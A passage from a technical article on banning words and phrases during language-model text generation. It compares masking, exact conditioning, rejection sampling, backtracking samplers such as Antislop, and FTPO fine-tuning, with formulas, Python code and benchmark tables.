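| A, then "whisper" | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| A, then another word | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

Neither opening contains the phrase, so the mask doesn't change the probability of choosing either one. If the sampler picks A, the mask blocks "whisper", and A's other endings share the full 0.60. Exact conditioning removes only the texts that contain the phrase, which have a probability of 0.54. The remaining texts have a total probability of 0.46, so A gets 0.06/0.46, or about 0.13.

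Opening A was likely mainly because of the ending that is now banned. Without the ban, B is almost seven times as common as A with another ending, and exact conditioning keeps that ratio. Masking makes A more common than B, and sentences like "Her voice was barely above a murmur" become ten times as common as before. With greedy decoding, every text would start with A.

The distortion gets worse as A's other endings get rarer. If A led to "whisper" 99.9% of the time, masking would still choose A in 60% of texts, whereas exact conditioning would choose it in about 0.15%. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a two-token example and adds that the effect compounds in longer texts.

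To write this as formulas, let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the model writes the complete text *x*, leaving truncation aside. Let *Z<sub>t</sub>* be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows at step *t*. Masking divides the probability of each chosen token by *Z<sub>t</sub>*, so for a text of *n* tokens that obeys the ban

$$P_{\text{mask}}(x) = \frac{P(x)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n} \qquad P_{\text{exact}}(x) = \frac{P(x)}{P(\text{ok})}$$

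where *P*(ok) is the probability that an unconstrained text obeys the ban. Exact conditioning divides every permitted text by the same number, here 0.46. Masking divides each text by its own product, which is 0.1 for the sentence with "murmur" and 1 for opening B. It therefore favours the very texts in which it had to remove the most.

In *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a customer who asks a shop for soccer shoes, which are out of stock. The model may only name products on the shop's list. It gives "soccer gloves" a probability of 0.06 and "used soccer shoes" 0.324. But 60% of its answers start with "soccer", and the gloves are the only listed product that starts with that word, so with masking the model answers "soccer gloves" 60% of the time.

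### How large the distortion can get

Researchers usually measure the distortion with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of ln(*P*<sub>exact</sub>/*P*<sub>mask</sub>) over texts drawn from *P*<sub>exact</sub>. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and 0.48 in the whisper example. It cannot exceed ln(1/*P*(ok)), because no *Z<sub>t</sub>* is above 1, so masking never makes a permitted text less likely than it was without masking. Ye and colleagues proved that for some models and constraints the divergence comes within a constant factor of this limit.

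If 98% of a model's answers obey the ban anyway, the divergence is at most 0.02. Banning a rare phrase therefore changes the output very little overall, although the few answers it affects may read badly. Enforcing a format is much harder. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B wrote test files for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of 500 fitted the required grammar. At that rate, the upper limit on the divergence is about 5.5. This helps explain why most research on the problem deals with formats.

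Exact conditioning, the usual target, only preserves the model's preferences among the texts that the ban allows. When the ban covers the right answer, as with Latitude's penalty on "Paris", almost all of those texts are wrong or evasive, so sampling them in the right proportions doesn't help. Exact conditioning can also steer the output away from a subject. Banning "Elara" makes answers about Jupiter's moons less likely, because they contain the name more often than other texts do.

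### The ideal correction

Let *h*(*x*<sub>≤*t*</sub>) be the probability that the model, continuing from the first *t* tokens, finishes a text that obeys the ban. The permitted texts that begin with those tokens have a total probability of *P*(*x*<sub>≤*t*</sub>) *h*(*x*<sub>≤*t*</sub>). Dividing this by the same total for the first *t* − 1 tokens gives the exact probability of the next token:

$$P_{\text{exact}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \, \frac{h(x_{\le t})}{h(x_{<t})}$$

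The ideal correction multiplies each candidate token's probability by the chance that the rest of the text will obey the ban if that token is chosen, then rescales the results so the probabilities sum to 1. Local masking treats this chance as 1 whenever it isn't zero.

In the example, *h* is 0.1 after opening A and 1 after opening B, which gives weights of 0.06 and 0.40. At temperature 1, multiplying a probability by *h* is the same as adding ln *h* to the logit, so the ideal correction is a logit bias that depends on the context, in this case −2.3 for A and zero for B.

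*h* is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible continuation. With Llama 3's vocabulary, there are about 10<sup>102</sup> possible sequences for the next 20 tokens. The available methods either correct the distribution by drawing several texts or replace *h* with an estimate.

### Redrawing until a text passes

Rejection sampling, which Ippolito and colleagues call retroactive censoring, reruns the model until an output passes. It doesn't need *h*, and the texts that pass follow *P*<sub>exact</sub>. In the whisper example, 46% of drafts pass, so the program needs 2.2 drafts on average.

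Longer texts pass less often. Melcer and colleagues put the share at (1 − *p*)<sup>*d*</sup> for *d* units of text that each violate the ban with probability *p*. If every sentence carries a 2% risk, about 36% of texts with 50 sentences pass. The program can save time by abandoning a draft at the first violation:

| Sentences in the text | Drafts that pass | Sentences generated per accepted text |
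|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 11 |
| 50 | 36% | 87 |
| 200 | 1.8% | about 2,800 |

Rejection sampling is a strong choice for short answers and rare phrases. It is exact, works with any ban that a program can check, and doesn't need access to the logits. But the reader has to wait until a draft passes, and the program needs a fallback for prompts where no draft passes, such as an answer generated with masking. A server can generate several drafts at once, but it should fix their order in advance and return the first one in that order that passes, because returning whichever passing draft finishes first would favour short answers.

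Redrawing only the sentence that failed would mean generating just 51 sentences for a text of 50. But it would keep the text that led up to the phrase, so the result would no longer be exact. The next section covers programs that redraw only part of the text.

### Learning from earlier drafts

Rejection sampling can make the same mistake repeatedly. ASAp, a method Kanghee Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts the probability of each failed text from the beginnings that led to it. If a draft fails with "Her voice was barely above a whisper", the program subtracts 0.54 from opening A, leaving 0.06 for A and 0.40 for B, so the next draft has exactly the right odds.

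Researchers disagree about how exact ASAp is, apparently because they describe different versions. In Melcer and colleagues' version, the program discards failed drafts, and every accepted text follows *P*<sub>exact</sub>. If the program also masks while it generates, it always returns a permitted text, but its early texts are biased. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 ASAp samples for the SQLite task were further from the target than samples from plain masking.

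*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) presents CARS, a method that gets more information from each draft. At every position in a draft, CARS records all the tokens that the rule forbids there, even if the draft itself passes. A draft that ends in "murmur" is therefore enough to record that "whisper" is forbidden after opening A. CARS stores these records in a prefix tree, where each point holds an upper limit on *h*. The limit starts at 1 and falls as CARS finds more forbidden continuations.

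Every text that CARS accepts follows *P*<sub>exact</sub>, and the share of accepted drafts never falls. When Parys and colleagues generated inputs for testing software, a simpler method that recorded only the failed text sometimes rejected over 99% of drafts even after 1,000 attempts. CARS lowered the rejection rate to between 70% and 95% after 100 attempts.

These gains would probably be smaller for a phrase ban. A record helps only if a later draft begins with the same tokens, and two drafts of a story usually diverge within a sentence. Melcer and colleagues point out that ASAp is about as slow as rejection sampling when errors can occur in many places. Each record also applies to only one prompt, so they help little with a chatbot that answers each question once. They are more useful to someone who needs hundreds of short texts, such as product names, from one prompt.

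### Correcting masked drafts

A program can also generate texts with the mask and then correct for the distortion. The correction needs only the product *Z*<sub>1</sub>*Z*<sub>2</sub>…*Z<sub>n</sub>*, which the sampler can compute while generating the text. Ye and colleagues accept each masked text with a probability equal to this product, so they accept a sentence with "murmur" 10% of the time and always accept opening B.

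The overall acceptance rate is again 46%, the same as for rejection sampling. The advantage is that every draft obeys the ban, so the program can stop after a fixed number of attempts and still return something. If none of the first *K* drafts passes, the method of Ye and colleagues generates *K* more and picks one with probability proportional to its product:

```python
import math, random

def sample(draft, tries):
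    # draft() returns a masked text and ln(Z1 * Z2 * ... * Zn)
    for _ in range(tries):
        text, log_w = draft()
        if random.random() < math.exp(log_w):
            return text
    pool = [draft() for _ in range(tries)]
    top = max(log_w for _, log_w in pool)
    weights = [math.exp(log_w - top) for _, log_w in pool]
    return random.choices([t for t, _ in pool], weights)[0]
```

The fallback introduces a small bias, which shrinks quickly as *K* grows. Logging the product is also useful for anyone who uses only a mask. A value near 1 means the mask hardly changed the probability of that text, while 0.001 means the mask made it 1,000 times as likely. Sorting a day's answers by this number, from lowest to highest, would put the most distorted ones first.

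Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which improves a text in steps. The program starts with a masked text, proposes another, and decides at random whether to switch. In the simplest version, it generates each proposal from scratch with the mask. It then switches with a probability equal to the new text's product divided by the old one's, or always if the new product is larger. In the whisper example, the program always accepts a change from A to B but accepts only 10% of changes from B to A. The share of texts that start with A then falls toward the exact 0.13:

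| Steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with opening A | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Ten steps of MCMC require generating 11 complete texts, while rejection sampling needs 2.2 on average and is exact. MCMC makes more sense when almost no unconstrained text passes. On grammars for small programs, ten steps of this version reduced the divergence to about a fifth of its value under masking. Two other versions, which kept the beginning of the current text and regenerated the rest, reduced it by factors of only 2.1 and 2.4.

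### Estimating the chance of success

All of these methods generate extra text for every answer. The alternative is to estimate *h* and apply the ideal correction at each step. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) does this with Ctrl-G, a system that uses a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model is a much simpler model of text. It moves from one hidden state to the next and draws each token with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

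That simplicity makes an exact calculation possible. Let *z* be the hidden state and *s* the state of the finite-state machine that enforces the rule. After the last token, the chance of success is 1 if the machine accepts and 0 if it doesn't. Ctrl-G then works backwards through the text:

$$h_t(z, s) = \sum_{z'} p(z' \mid z) \sum_{x} p(x \mid z')\, h_{t+1}\big(z', \delta(s, x)\big)$$

Here δ(*s*, *x*) is the machine's next state after token *x*. Ctrl-G combines these values with the hidden Markov model's hidden-state probabilities given the text so far to estimate *h* for each candidate token. The estimate is zero for any token that makes obeying the rule impossible, which guarantees that the output obeys it.

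Sampling *n* tokens takes time proportional to *nmh*<sup>2</sup>, where *m* is the number of transitions in the machine and *h*, in this formula only, is the number of hidden states. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues used a hidden Markov model with 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters. They trained it on 5 million texts from the language model. It doesn't have to be retrained when the rule changes, but each language model needs its own hidden Markov model.

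Banning a single phrase takes only a small machine, but a banlist whose machine has 20,001 states would require about 655 million values of *h<sub>t</sub>*(*z*, *s*) for every position in the text. These values don't depend on the prompt, so a server could in principle compute them once per banlist, but storing them would be a serious problem.

Zhang and colleagues show what the estimate adds by requiring a sentence to end in "in the park". A tool that only masks tokens attached those words to unrelated text, while Ctrl-G, which uses the estimate, produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park". A ban uses the same calculation, but to steer the text away from a phrase early enough.

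In *The Parser Already Knows* (August 2026), Özgü, Wu and colleagues use a much smaller estimator called SHIM. It predicts *h* from the candidate token and the state of the software that enforces the grammar. To train it, they generate 1,000 texts without constraints and label every token by whether its finished text fits the grammar. Training takes at most five minutes. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of its prediction for each permitted token to that token's logit.

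They tested two estimators, a logistic regression and a small neural network, on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. These are the averages:

| Method | Divergence | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, candidate token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |

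The two full versions reduced the divergence by a factor of 4 to 5 and took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. The logistic regression was even faster than masking, probably because it avoided choices that force a long completion. On database queries, the logistic regression lowered the divergence in three of four cases but raised it from 0.251 to 0.375 in the fourth.

The version that uses only the candidate token amounts to a fixed logit bias learned from data. It beat masking on just half of the 14 grammars.

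SHIM could be adapted to a phrase ban by using the state of the ban's machine, which tracks partial matches such as "barely above a" for a longer banned phrase. But the training set would have to be larger, because if only 2% of texts contain a banned phrase, 1,000 texts include about 20 examples of failure.

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, September 2026) changes the model itself. In its example, a grammar blocks "great" and "huge", so the model chooses "real" and produces "real disaster", although "major success" was also permitted. The method has the model generate texts under the mask, then uses reinforcement learning to make the better ones more likely. An unchanged copy of the model scores each text by combining how probable the text is given the input with how well the copy can reconstruct the input from it.

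This training raised the scores for greedy masked decoding by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three sizes of Llama model, without slowing generation. It is meant to improve answers rather than reproduce *P*<sub>exact</sub>, so the trained model's preferences can differ from the original's. Each new grammar requires new training, so the method is a poor fit for a banlist that changes every week.

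Diffusion language models need a different method because they fill in many positions at once. Two neighbouring positions can each hold a harmless word while the pair forms a banned phrase, so masking each position separately isn't enough. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, July 2026) solves this for any rule that a finite-state machine can express. At each step, a diffusion model predicts every position independently, so the method can sample exactly from the combinations that the machine accepts. It is exact only within each step, so the finished text doesn't exactly follow the model's overall distribution under the rule. In a test on function calls, the method took 4% longer than unconstrained generation.

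### Tests on actual bans

Only two of these methods have published results for a ban on words or letters:

| Method | Tested on |
|---|---|
| Approximately aligned decoding | a banned letter |
| Gen-C | a profanity list, Sudoku, shortest paths |
| CARS | inputs for testing software, molecules, database queries |
| MCMC | small programs, sentence structure, inputs for testing software |
| Ye and colleagues | choosing from long lists of permitted answers |
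| Ctrl-G | required words, text length |
| SHIM | formulas, database queries |
| GrammarRL | sign-language notation, categories, names |
| Dang and Ermon | function calls, puzzles, database queries, mathematics |

Zhang and colleagues mention banning bad words with Ctrl-G only as future work.

Melcer and colleagues developed approximately aligned decoding as a compromise between masking and ASAp. After a violation, it lowers the probability of the failed text as ASAp does, but it usually keeps most of the draft and regenerates only the end. They first simulated a model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability, and measured the divergence over 10,000 samples:

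| Banned sequences | Masking | Approximately aligned | ASAp |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 |
| AAA | 0.0075 | 0.0046 | 0.0014 |
| AAA, AAC | 0.0429 | 0.0157 | 0.0012 |
| everything that starts with A, except AAC | 0.3836 | 0.1540 | 0.0014 |

The 0.0014 in the first row is sampling noise. Banning one sequence out of 27 distorts the output only slightly, even with plain masking. The distortion is much greater when the ban rules out nearly every continuation of a common beginning.

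The researchers then asked Mistral 7B for short texts that avoid a given vowel. Most English sentences would break this ban, so it interferes with a text far more often than a phrase ban would. Asked for a history of artificial intelligence without the letter "a", the masked model wrote of "investiging computionl modeles" and of a pioneer named "Clrk Quincy Shrffngton", and it replaced some of the missing letters with Cyrillic ones. It kept starting words that it couldn't finish. ASAp got no further than "History of Intelligence" within its limit of 2,000 model calls. Approximately aligned decoding produced a fluent paragraph about "intelligent technology" and expert systems. The researchers present these outputs as representative.

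*Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024) reports the closest test to ordinary phrase banning. Its method, Gen-C, first generates a draft without the ban. For each position, it then calculates how probable every other token would be if the rest of the draft stayed the same. Gen-C treats the positions as independent, which gives a distribution of texts similar to the draft that is simple enough to sample from exactly under the ban. In the paper's example, a draft that says a man is full of something obscene becomes "He's full time employed".

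This simple distribution differs from the model's own, so Gen-C produces several candidates and picks one at random, with weights based on how probable each candidate is under the real model and how likely Gen-C was to propose it. The test used five candidates. With unlimited candidates, the result would follow *P*<sub>exact</sub>.

Ahmed and colleagues applied Gen-C to Llama3-8B with a public list of profanity, slurs and swear words. They took 10,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text beginnings that range from harmless to very toxic, and had the model add up to 20 tokens to each. Perspective API, an automated scorer, rated the toxicity of the completions. The comparison method, word banning, is a local mask. The percentages are the shares of prompts with at least one toxic completion:

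| Method | Toxic prompts | Nontoxic prompts | All prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 38.3% | 7.6% | 14.3% | 14.45 |
| Word banning | 32.4% | 6.9% | 12.5% | 14.50 |
| Gen-C | 28.0% | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.50 |

With the same list, Gen-C lowered the rate on toxic prompts by 10.3 percentage points and word banning lowered it by 5.9. We would expect this if a mask blocks the swear word but keeps the hostile sentence that led up to it. The overall rates imply that about 2,200 of the prompts were toxic, so the 4.4-point gap is unlikely to be chance. However, the paper gives the number of completions per prompt as 5 in one place and 25 in another.

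Perplexity, measured with the larger Llama3-70B, rose by only 0.05 with either method. Because it is an average over all completions, it would hardly change if the ban badly damaged a few of them. Even with Gen-C, more than a quarter of the toxic prompts led to a toxic completion, although no completion contained a listed word.

Gen-C also needs a lot of computation. With Llama 3's vocabulary, there are about 2.6 million ways to change one token of a 20-token draft, and the researchers considered only the most probable ones because they lacked the computing power for the rest. They didn't report how long the toxicity test took or compare Gen-C with rejection sampling, which is exact and would probably have needed only a few drafts for most of these short completions.

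## Going back when a banned phrase appears

When a banned phrase appears, backtracking keeps the text before it and resamples from that point. This avoids regenerating a whole story because of one cliché near the end. The method doesn't reproduce the model's own probabilities exactly. Several programs for running models at home offer it, and Paech and colleagues have tested it with banlists of up to 8,000 entries.

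### The Antislop sampler step by step

The sampler of Paech and colleagues works like this:

1. The model scores the next token. The sampler draws one and stores the most probable candidates for that position.
2. The sampler searches the decoded text for banned words, phrases and regex matches.
3. If it finds a match, it deletes the token that contains the first character of the match and everything after it.
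4. It multiplies the stored probability of that first token by 10<sup>−10*s*</sup>, where *s* is the ban strength, a setting between 0 and 1.
5. It applies min-p to the stored candidates and draws again.
6. If it draws the same token as before, it ignores the phrase at that position from then on, because otherwise it could loop forever.

This is the core of it in Python:

```python
def generate(model, draw, find, s, limit):
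    tokens, probs, lowered = [], [], set()
    while len(tokens) < limit:
        n = len(tokens)
        if len(probs) == n:
            probs.append(model(tokens))
        tokens.append(draw(probs[n]))
        hit = find(tokens, lowered)
        if hit is not None:
            first = tokens[hit]
            probs[hit][first] *= 10 ** (-10 * s)
            lowered = {x for x in lowered if x[0] <= hit}
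            lowered.add((hit, first))
            del tokens[hit:], probs[hit + 1:]
    return tokens
```

Here `model` returns a dictionary of candidates and their probabilities, and `draw` applies min-p and picks one. `find` returns the position where a banned phrase starts, or `None`. It skips any phrase whose position and first token are already in `lowered`.

At temperature 1, the factor 10<sup>−10*s*</sup> has the same effect as a logit bias of −23*s*. A strength of 0.2 corresponds to a bias of −4.6, and a strength of 1 to −23. Unlike an ordinary logit bias, this one applies at only one position, after the whole phrase has appeared there.

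### How a soft ban treats "tapestry"

In an example from Paech and colleagues, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the banlist. The model writes "The art of Tapestry", and the sampler goes back to the position before "Tapestry", where that word had a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", had 0.0005. With a ban strength of 0.2, the sampler lowers "Tapestry" to 0.99 × 10<sup>−2</sup> = 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about 5% as likely as "Tapestry", and min-p, set to 0.1, removes any candidate below 10%. "Tapestry" is the only candidate left, so the sampler draws it again and leaves it in the essay.

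The outcome changes quickly as the strength increases. Here is the same calculation for other values, counting only these two tokens:

| Strength *s* | "Tapestry" | "Mural" | Result with min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0099 | 0.0005 | always "Tapestry" |
| 0.3 | 0.00099 | 0.0005 | "Tapestry" twice as likely |
| 0.4 | 0.000099 | 0.0005 | "Mural" five times as likely |
| 0.5 | 0.0000099 | 0.0005 | always "Mural" |

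Each 0.1 increase in strength divides the probability by ten, so the useful range for a soft ban is narrow. The result also depends on min-p, which is 0.01 in the configuration that Paech and colleagues publish for generating training data. With that setting and a strength of 0.2, "Mural" would get through about 5% of the time.

A strength of 1 is effectively a hard ban, but by default the published software keeps the phrase if no other candidate passes the truncation rules. With the `generation_force_backtrack` option, it instead switches off temperature, min-p, top-p and top-k one after another until it finds a permitted token. It can still run out of stored candidates, so an operator who needs a guarantee should also filter the finished text.

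### What going back does to the odds

Going back spreads the probability of a banned text over more alternatives than masking does, as Melcer and colleagues note of their own method. How well this works depends on where the banlist entry starts.

In the whisper example from the previous section, opening A ("Her voice was barely above a") had a probability of 0.6 and led to "whisper" 90% of the time. If the entry is "above a whisper", the sampler goes back only as far as "above". It might then write "Her voice was barely audible", but it doesn't reconsider opening B ("She spoke so softly that"). If the entry is the whole sentence, the sampler goes back to the choice between the two openings. The 54% of texts that reached "whisper" then all switch to B, provided the sampler removes A after a match. Even a strength of 0.2 is enough to remove A here, since it lowers A's probability to 0.006 and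 min-p cuts off everything below 0.04.

| Method | A with another ending | B |
|---|---|---|
| Local masking | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Backtracking to the opening | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Exact conditioning | 0.13 | 0.87 |

Backtracking therefore overcorrects. It penalises A for the banned ending and so loses some of the harmless sentences that A would have led to. It is still much closer to the target than masking, with a divergence of 0.03 instead of 0.48. In this example, A gets 0.46 times its exact share, where 0.46 is the probability that an unconstrained text obeys the ban. If the phrase appeared in only 2% of texts, the factor would be 0.98 and the error would be small.

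*AdapTrack* (2025) corrects this by deciding at random whether to go back. In its example, a model is writing code and the function name `matrix_rank` is invalid. The model starts the name with `matrix` 60.46% of the time and then almost always continues to `rank`. With the invalid name excluded, `matrix` should have a probability of only 0.55%, so the program uses rejection sampling to keep it that often. In the whisper example, the program would keep A with a probability of 0.13/0.60, or about 22%, and otherwise switch to B, which gives the exact probabilities.

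Other programs could go back a fixed distance. Paech and colleagues mention a method by Yiming Zhang's team that trains the model to write a special reset token when its text becomes unsafe and then retry the current sentence. With the Antislop sampler, an operator can get a similar effect with a regex that starts earlier, such as `\bher voice\b.{0,30}above a whisper`. The sampler then returns to "her" and can choose a different subject for the sentence.

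### Streaming and remote models

A program that displays an answer as it is generated has to hold back any text that could still become part of a banned phrase. The local program KoboldCpp delays its output in proportion to the longest phrase on the list, according to its release notes for version 1.76. At 50 tokens per second, a five-token phrase causes a delay of a tenth of a second. The pattern for "It's not X, it's Y" can match about 100 characters, which would cause a delay of around half a second. A program could reduce the delay by using a finite-state machine to hold back text only when it ends with the beginning of a banned phrase.

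Backtracking also works with a model on another computer, as long as the server can continue a half-finished answer and return the probabilities of the top candidates. Paech and colleagues offer two versions of their sampler. One runs inside Hugging Face's Transformers library, handles one request at a time and supports streaming. The other works with any server that accepts OpenAI-style text completion requests and returns the top candidates' probabilities.

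The second version requests text in chunks. The published configuration uses 20-token chunks and stores 20 candidates per position. The program can draw a replacement from the stored candidates without another request, but it checks for banned phrases only after a chunk is complete. If a phrase ends before the chunk does, the program also discards the tokens after it, about ten on average.

### String bans in local software

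Several programs for running open models have built-in backtracking, usually called "string ban" or "phrase ban". In ExLlamaV2, a library for consumer graphics cards, the operator passes a list called `banned_strings` with a request. An example in the documentation uses the prompt "You can lead a horse to water" and bans "make it drink". Paech and colleagues describe ExLlama's feature as a hard ban that is otherwise similar to their own. The feature is also available through TabbyAPI, a server built on ExLlamaV2.

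KoboldCpp added phrase banning in October 2024. Version 1.76 ignored capitalization and accepted up to 48 phrases, which is enough for a personal list of clichés but not for the banlists in the experiments below. ik_llama.cpp, a faster fork of llama.cpp, also lists a string ban for all text completions among its features.

Going back is harder when other parts of the sampler keep a history. A repetition penalty, for example, would count deleted words unless the program restored its earlier state. In March 2026, the developer dungquixote42 (2026) fixed a similar problem in ik_llama.cpp, where a sampler's running totals also had to return to their earlier values. Anyone combining a string ban with other samplers or a grammar should check that all of them rewind together.

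Two other samplers for local models, XTC and DRY, cannot detect a phrase that appears once in each of many stories. XTC removes the most probable tokens when several are above a threshold, whether or not they belong to a cliché. DRY only prevents the model from repeating a sequence already in the same text.

Users can also easily put a phrase list into software that doesn't support one. Sukino publishes a banlist for the chat program SillyTavern, which users paste into a field labelled "Banned Tokens/Strings". The list comes with a warning that it works only with KoboldCpp, TabbyAPI and other software based on ExLlama. Other programs and online services would ban the individual tokens, which would "break the model".

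### Tests with thousands of banned phrases

Paech and colleagues measured how much this can harm writing quality. They had gemma-3-12b respond to 1,000 creative writing prompts with banlists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 entries. OpenAI's GPT-5 rated the stories on six criteria, including grammar, coherence, repetition and overall quality. Without a ban, the average score was 67.8 out of 100.

The Antislop sampler removed every listed phrase, and the score rose slightly. With token banning, which used a logit bias of −100, the score fell to 28 when the list had 8,000 entries. The resulting stories were repetitive, misspelled and incoherent, and Paech and colleagues call the method unusable even with 2,000 entries. This is unsurprising, because half the entries in a 2,000-entry list are word pairs and triples, and penalising the first token of "heart hammered ribs" stops the model from writing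 "heart" at all.

However, token banning is a weak baseline. The experiment didn't include a bad-words list that checks the preceding tokens or a mask from a finite-state machine, either of which would still allow "heart" in other sentences. The results show that backtracking is far better than penalising tokens everywhere, but they don't show that it beats a mask that takes context into account.

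The sampler can also ban text that matches a regex. The small model qwen3-4b often used variants of "not X, but Y", and banning five patterns eliminated them. The researchers also repeated the main comparison with 96 prompts from a different creative writing collection and found similar results.

All of these tests used fiction, and no human raters scored the results. GPT-5 can detect misspellings and loops, but its scores are weaker evidence that readers would like the stories more. Paech and colleagues call for human ratings and for tests on other kinds of writing, including toxic text. Nobody outside the team appears to have repeated the experiments. The technique's use in KoboldCpp and ExLlama is evidence that it is practical, but not that it improves quality.

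### The cost in speed

With vLLM on one Nvidia H100 graphics card, the sampler reduced throughput by 69% with 1,000 entries and by 96% with 8,000, so the same work took about three times and 25 times as long, respectively. By comparison, masks from XGrammar-2 reduced throughput by at most 6% in the tool-call test described earlier.

Large banlists can make the sampler go back hundreds of times in one answer, but discarded text probably explains only part of the loss of speed. If the sampler goes back 300 times in a 1,000-token answer and discards 15 tokens each time, the model generates 5,500 tokens to keep 1,000, a loss of 82%. Starting hundreds of new requests and repeatedly searching the text would account for much of the rest. Paech and colleagues say that building the sampler into vLLM would avoid the overhead of working in chunks.

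They describe their figures as a worst case, since few people need thousands of entries. A list of 20 clichés might produce one match per 1,000 tokens. If the sampler discards 15 tokens at that match, the model generates 1.5% more tokens and has to handle one extra request. The slowdown depends on how often the phrases occur, so one very common word on the list can slow generation more than hundreds of rare phrases.

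### When the prompt demands the phrase

Paech and colleagues tested whether a soft ban allows a banned phrase when the user asks for it. They told the model to write a 500-word story containing the phrase exactly three times.

The sampler did best at a strength of 0.4, where it removed about 90% of the banned phrases from ordinary stories and fully permitted them when the prompt demanded them. An operator who wants to remove every banned phrase needs a strength near 1, which would also block phrases the user explicitly requests.

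A strength of 0.4 isn't safe for every request either. In the tapestry example, it would favour "Mural" by five to one, even though the user asked for an essay on tapestries. An instruction to use an exact phrase three times probably makes the model more certain than a choice of subject does. Several strengths are worth testing on requests that mention the banned words in different ways, such as questions about them, quotations and essay topics.

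### Turning deleted phrases into training data

Training the model not to begin banned phrases avoids the slowdown from going back. Each time the sampler goes back, it produces a training example containing the text before the banned phrase, the token that started the phrase, and the alternatives that passed min-p. In one example, the text is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen alternatives are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

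Paech and colleagues use these examples in Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which trains only the choice of the next token. For each chosen token *c* and rejected token *r*, let Δ<sub>*c*</sub> be the logit of *c* minus the logit of *r*. The first part of the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c \ln\left(1 + e^{m - \Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_c w_c}$$

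where *m* is a margin, 2 by default. If "Freya" is 1 behind "Elara", its term is 3.05, and if it is 1 ahead, the term is 1.31. The weight *w<sub>c</sub>* falls as a chosen token approaches the margin and reaches zero when it leads by 2, so training stops pushing that token.

Two more parts limit side effects:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{target}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{other}}$$

*L*<sub>target</sub> penalises changes to the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens, but only beyond an allowance. *L*<sub>other</sub> penalises any change to the logits of the rest of the vocabulary. Both use squared differences from the original model's logits. Penalising changes in probability would work less well, because lowering the probability of "Elara" raises the probabilities of other tokens, and the penalty would then act on unrelated tokens.

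The researchers removed or strengthened these safeguards one at a time with gemma-3-12b:

| Setting | Phrases removed | Quality | Change in rejected logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 67.8 | 0 |
| Default FTPO | 84.5% | 67.9 | −3.9 |
| Margin effectively disabled | 98.2% | 19.6 | −7.0 |
| No *L*<sub>target</sub> | 94.5% | 39.7 | −8.3 |
| Strong *L*<sub>target</sub> | 55.9% | 69.7 | −1.5 |

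With the default settings, the rejected logits fell by 3.9 on average and the chosen ones rose by 1.2. This is like a moderate logit bias that the model has learned to apply where the phrase would begin. Larger changes removed more phrases but ruined the writing.

### FTPO compared with DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a widely used way to train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Paech and colleagues gave it the same kind of single-token examples, with one chosen token for each. In that case its loss simplifies to

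$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \ln\left(1 + e^{-\beta(\Delta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})}\right)$$

where Δ<sub>ref</sub> is the gap between the two tokens in the original model and β controls how closely training stays to that model. DPO has no margin at which it stops. With the β of 0.1 in the main experiment, the push is still more than half its initial strength after the gap has widened by 10, a huge change for a logit. The loss also contains no term for the rest of the vocabulary.

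These are the results for gemma-3-12b. Claude Sonnet 4 scored long stories of about 30,000 tokens, and diversity measures how varied the vocabulary is, with the original model at 100:

| Training | Phrases removed | Quality | Long stories | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 entries | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 4,000 entries | 90.2% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
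| FTPO, 8,000 entries | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 entries | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 4,000 entries | 80.6% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO, 8,000 entries | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO removed more phrases than DPO with every list and did much less damage. But with the 2,000-entry list, its score for long stories fell by almost 4 points, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 59.0% to 55.9%. Neither drop appeared with 8,000 entries, so they may be mostly noise. On school mathematics problems, FTPO lost at most 1.2 points and DPO lost up to 4.1.

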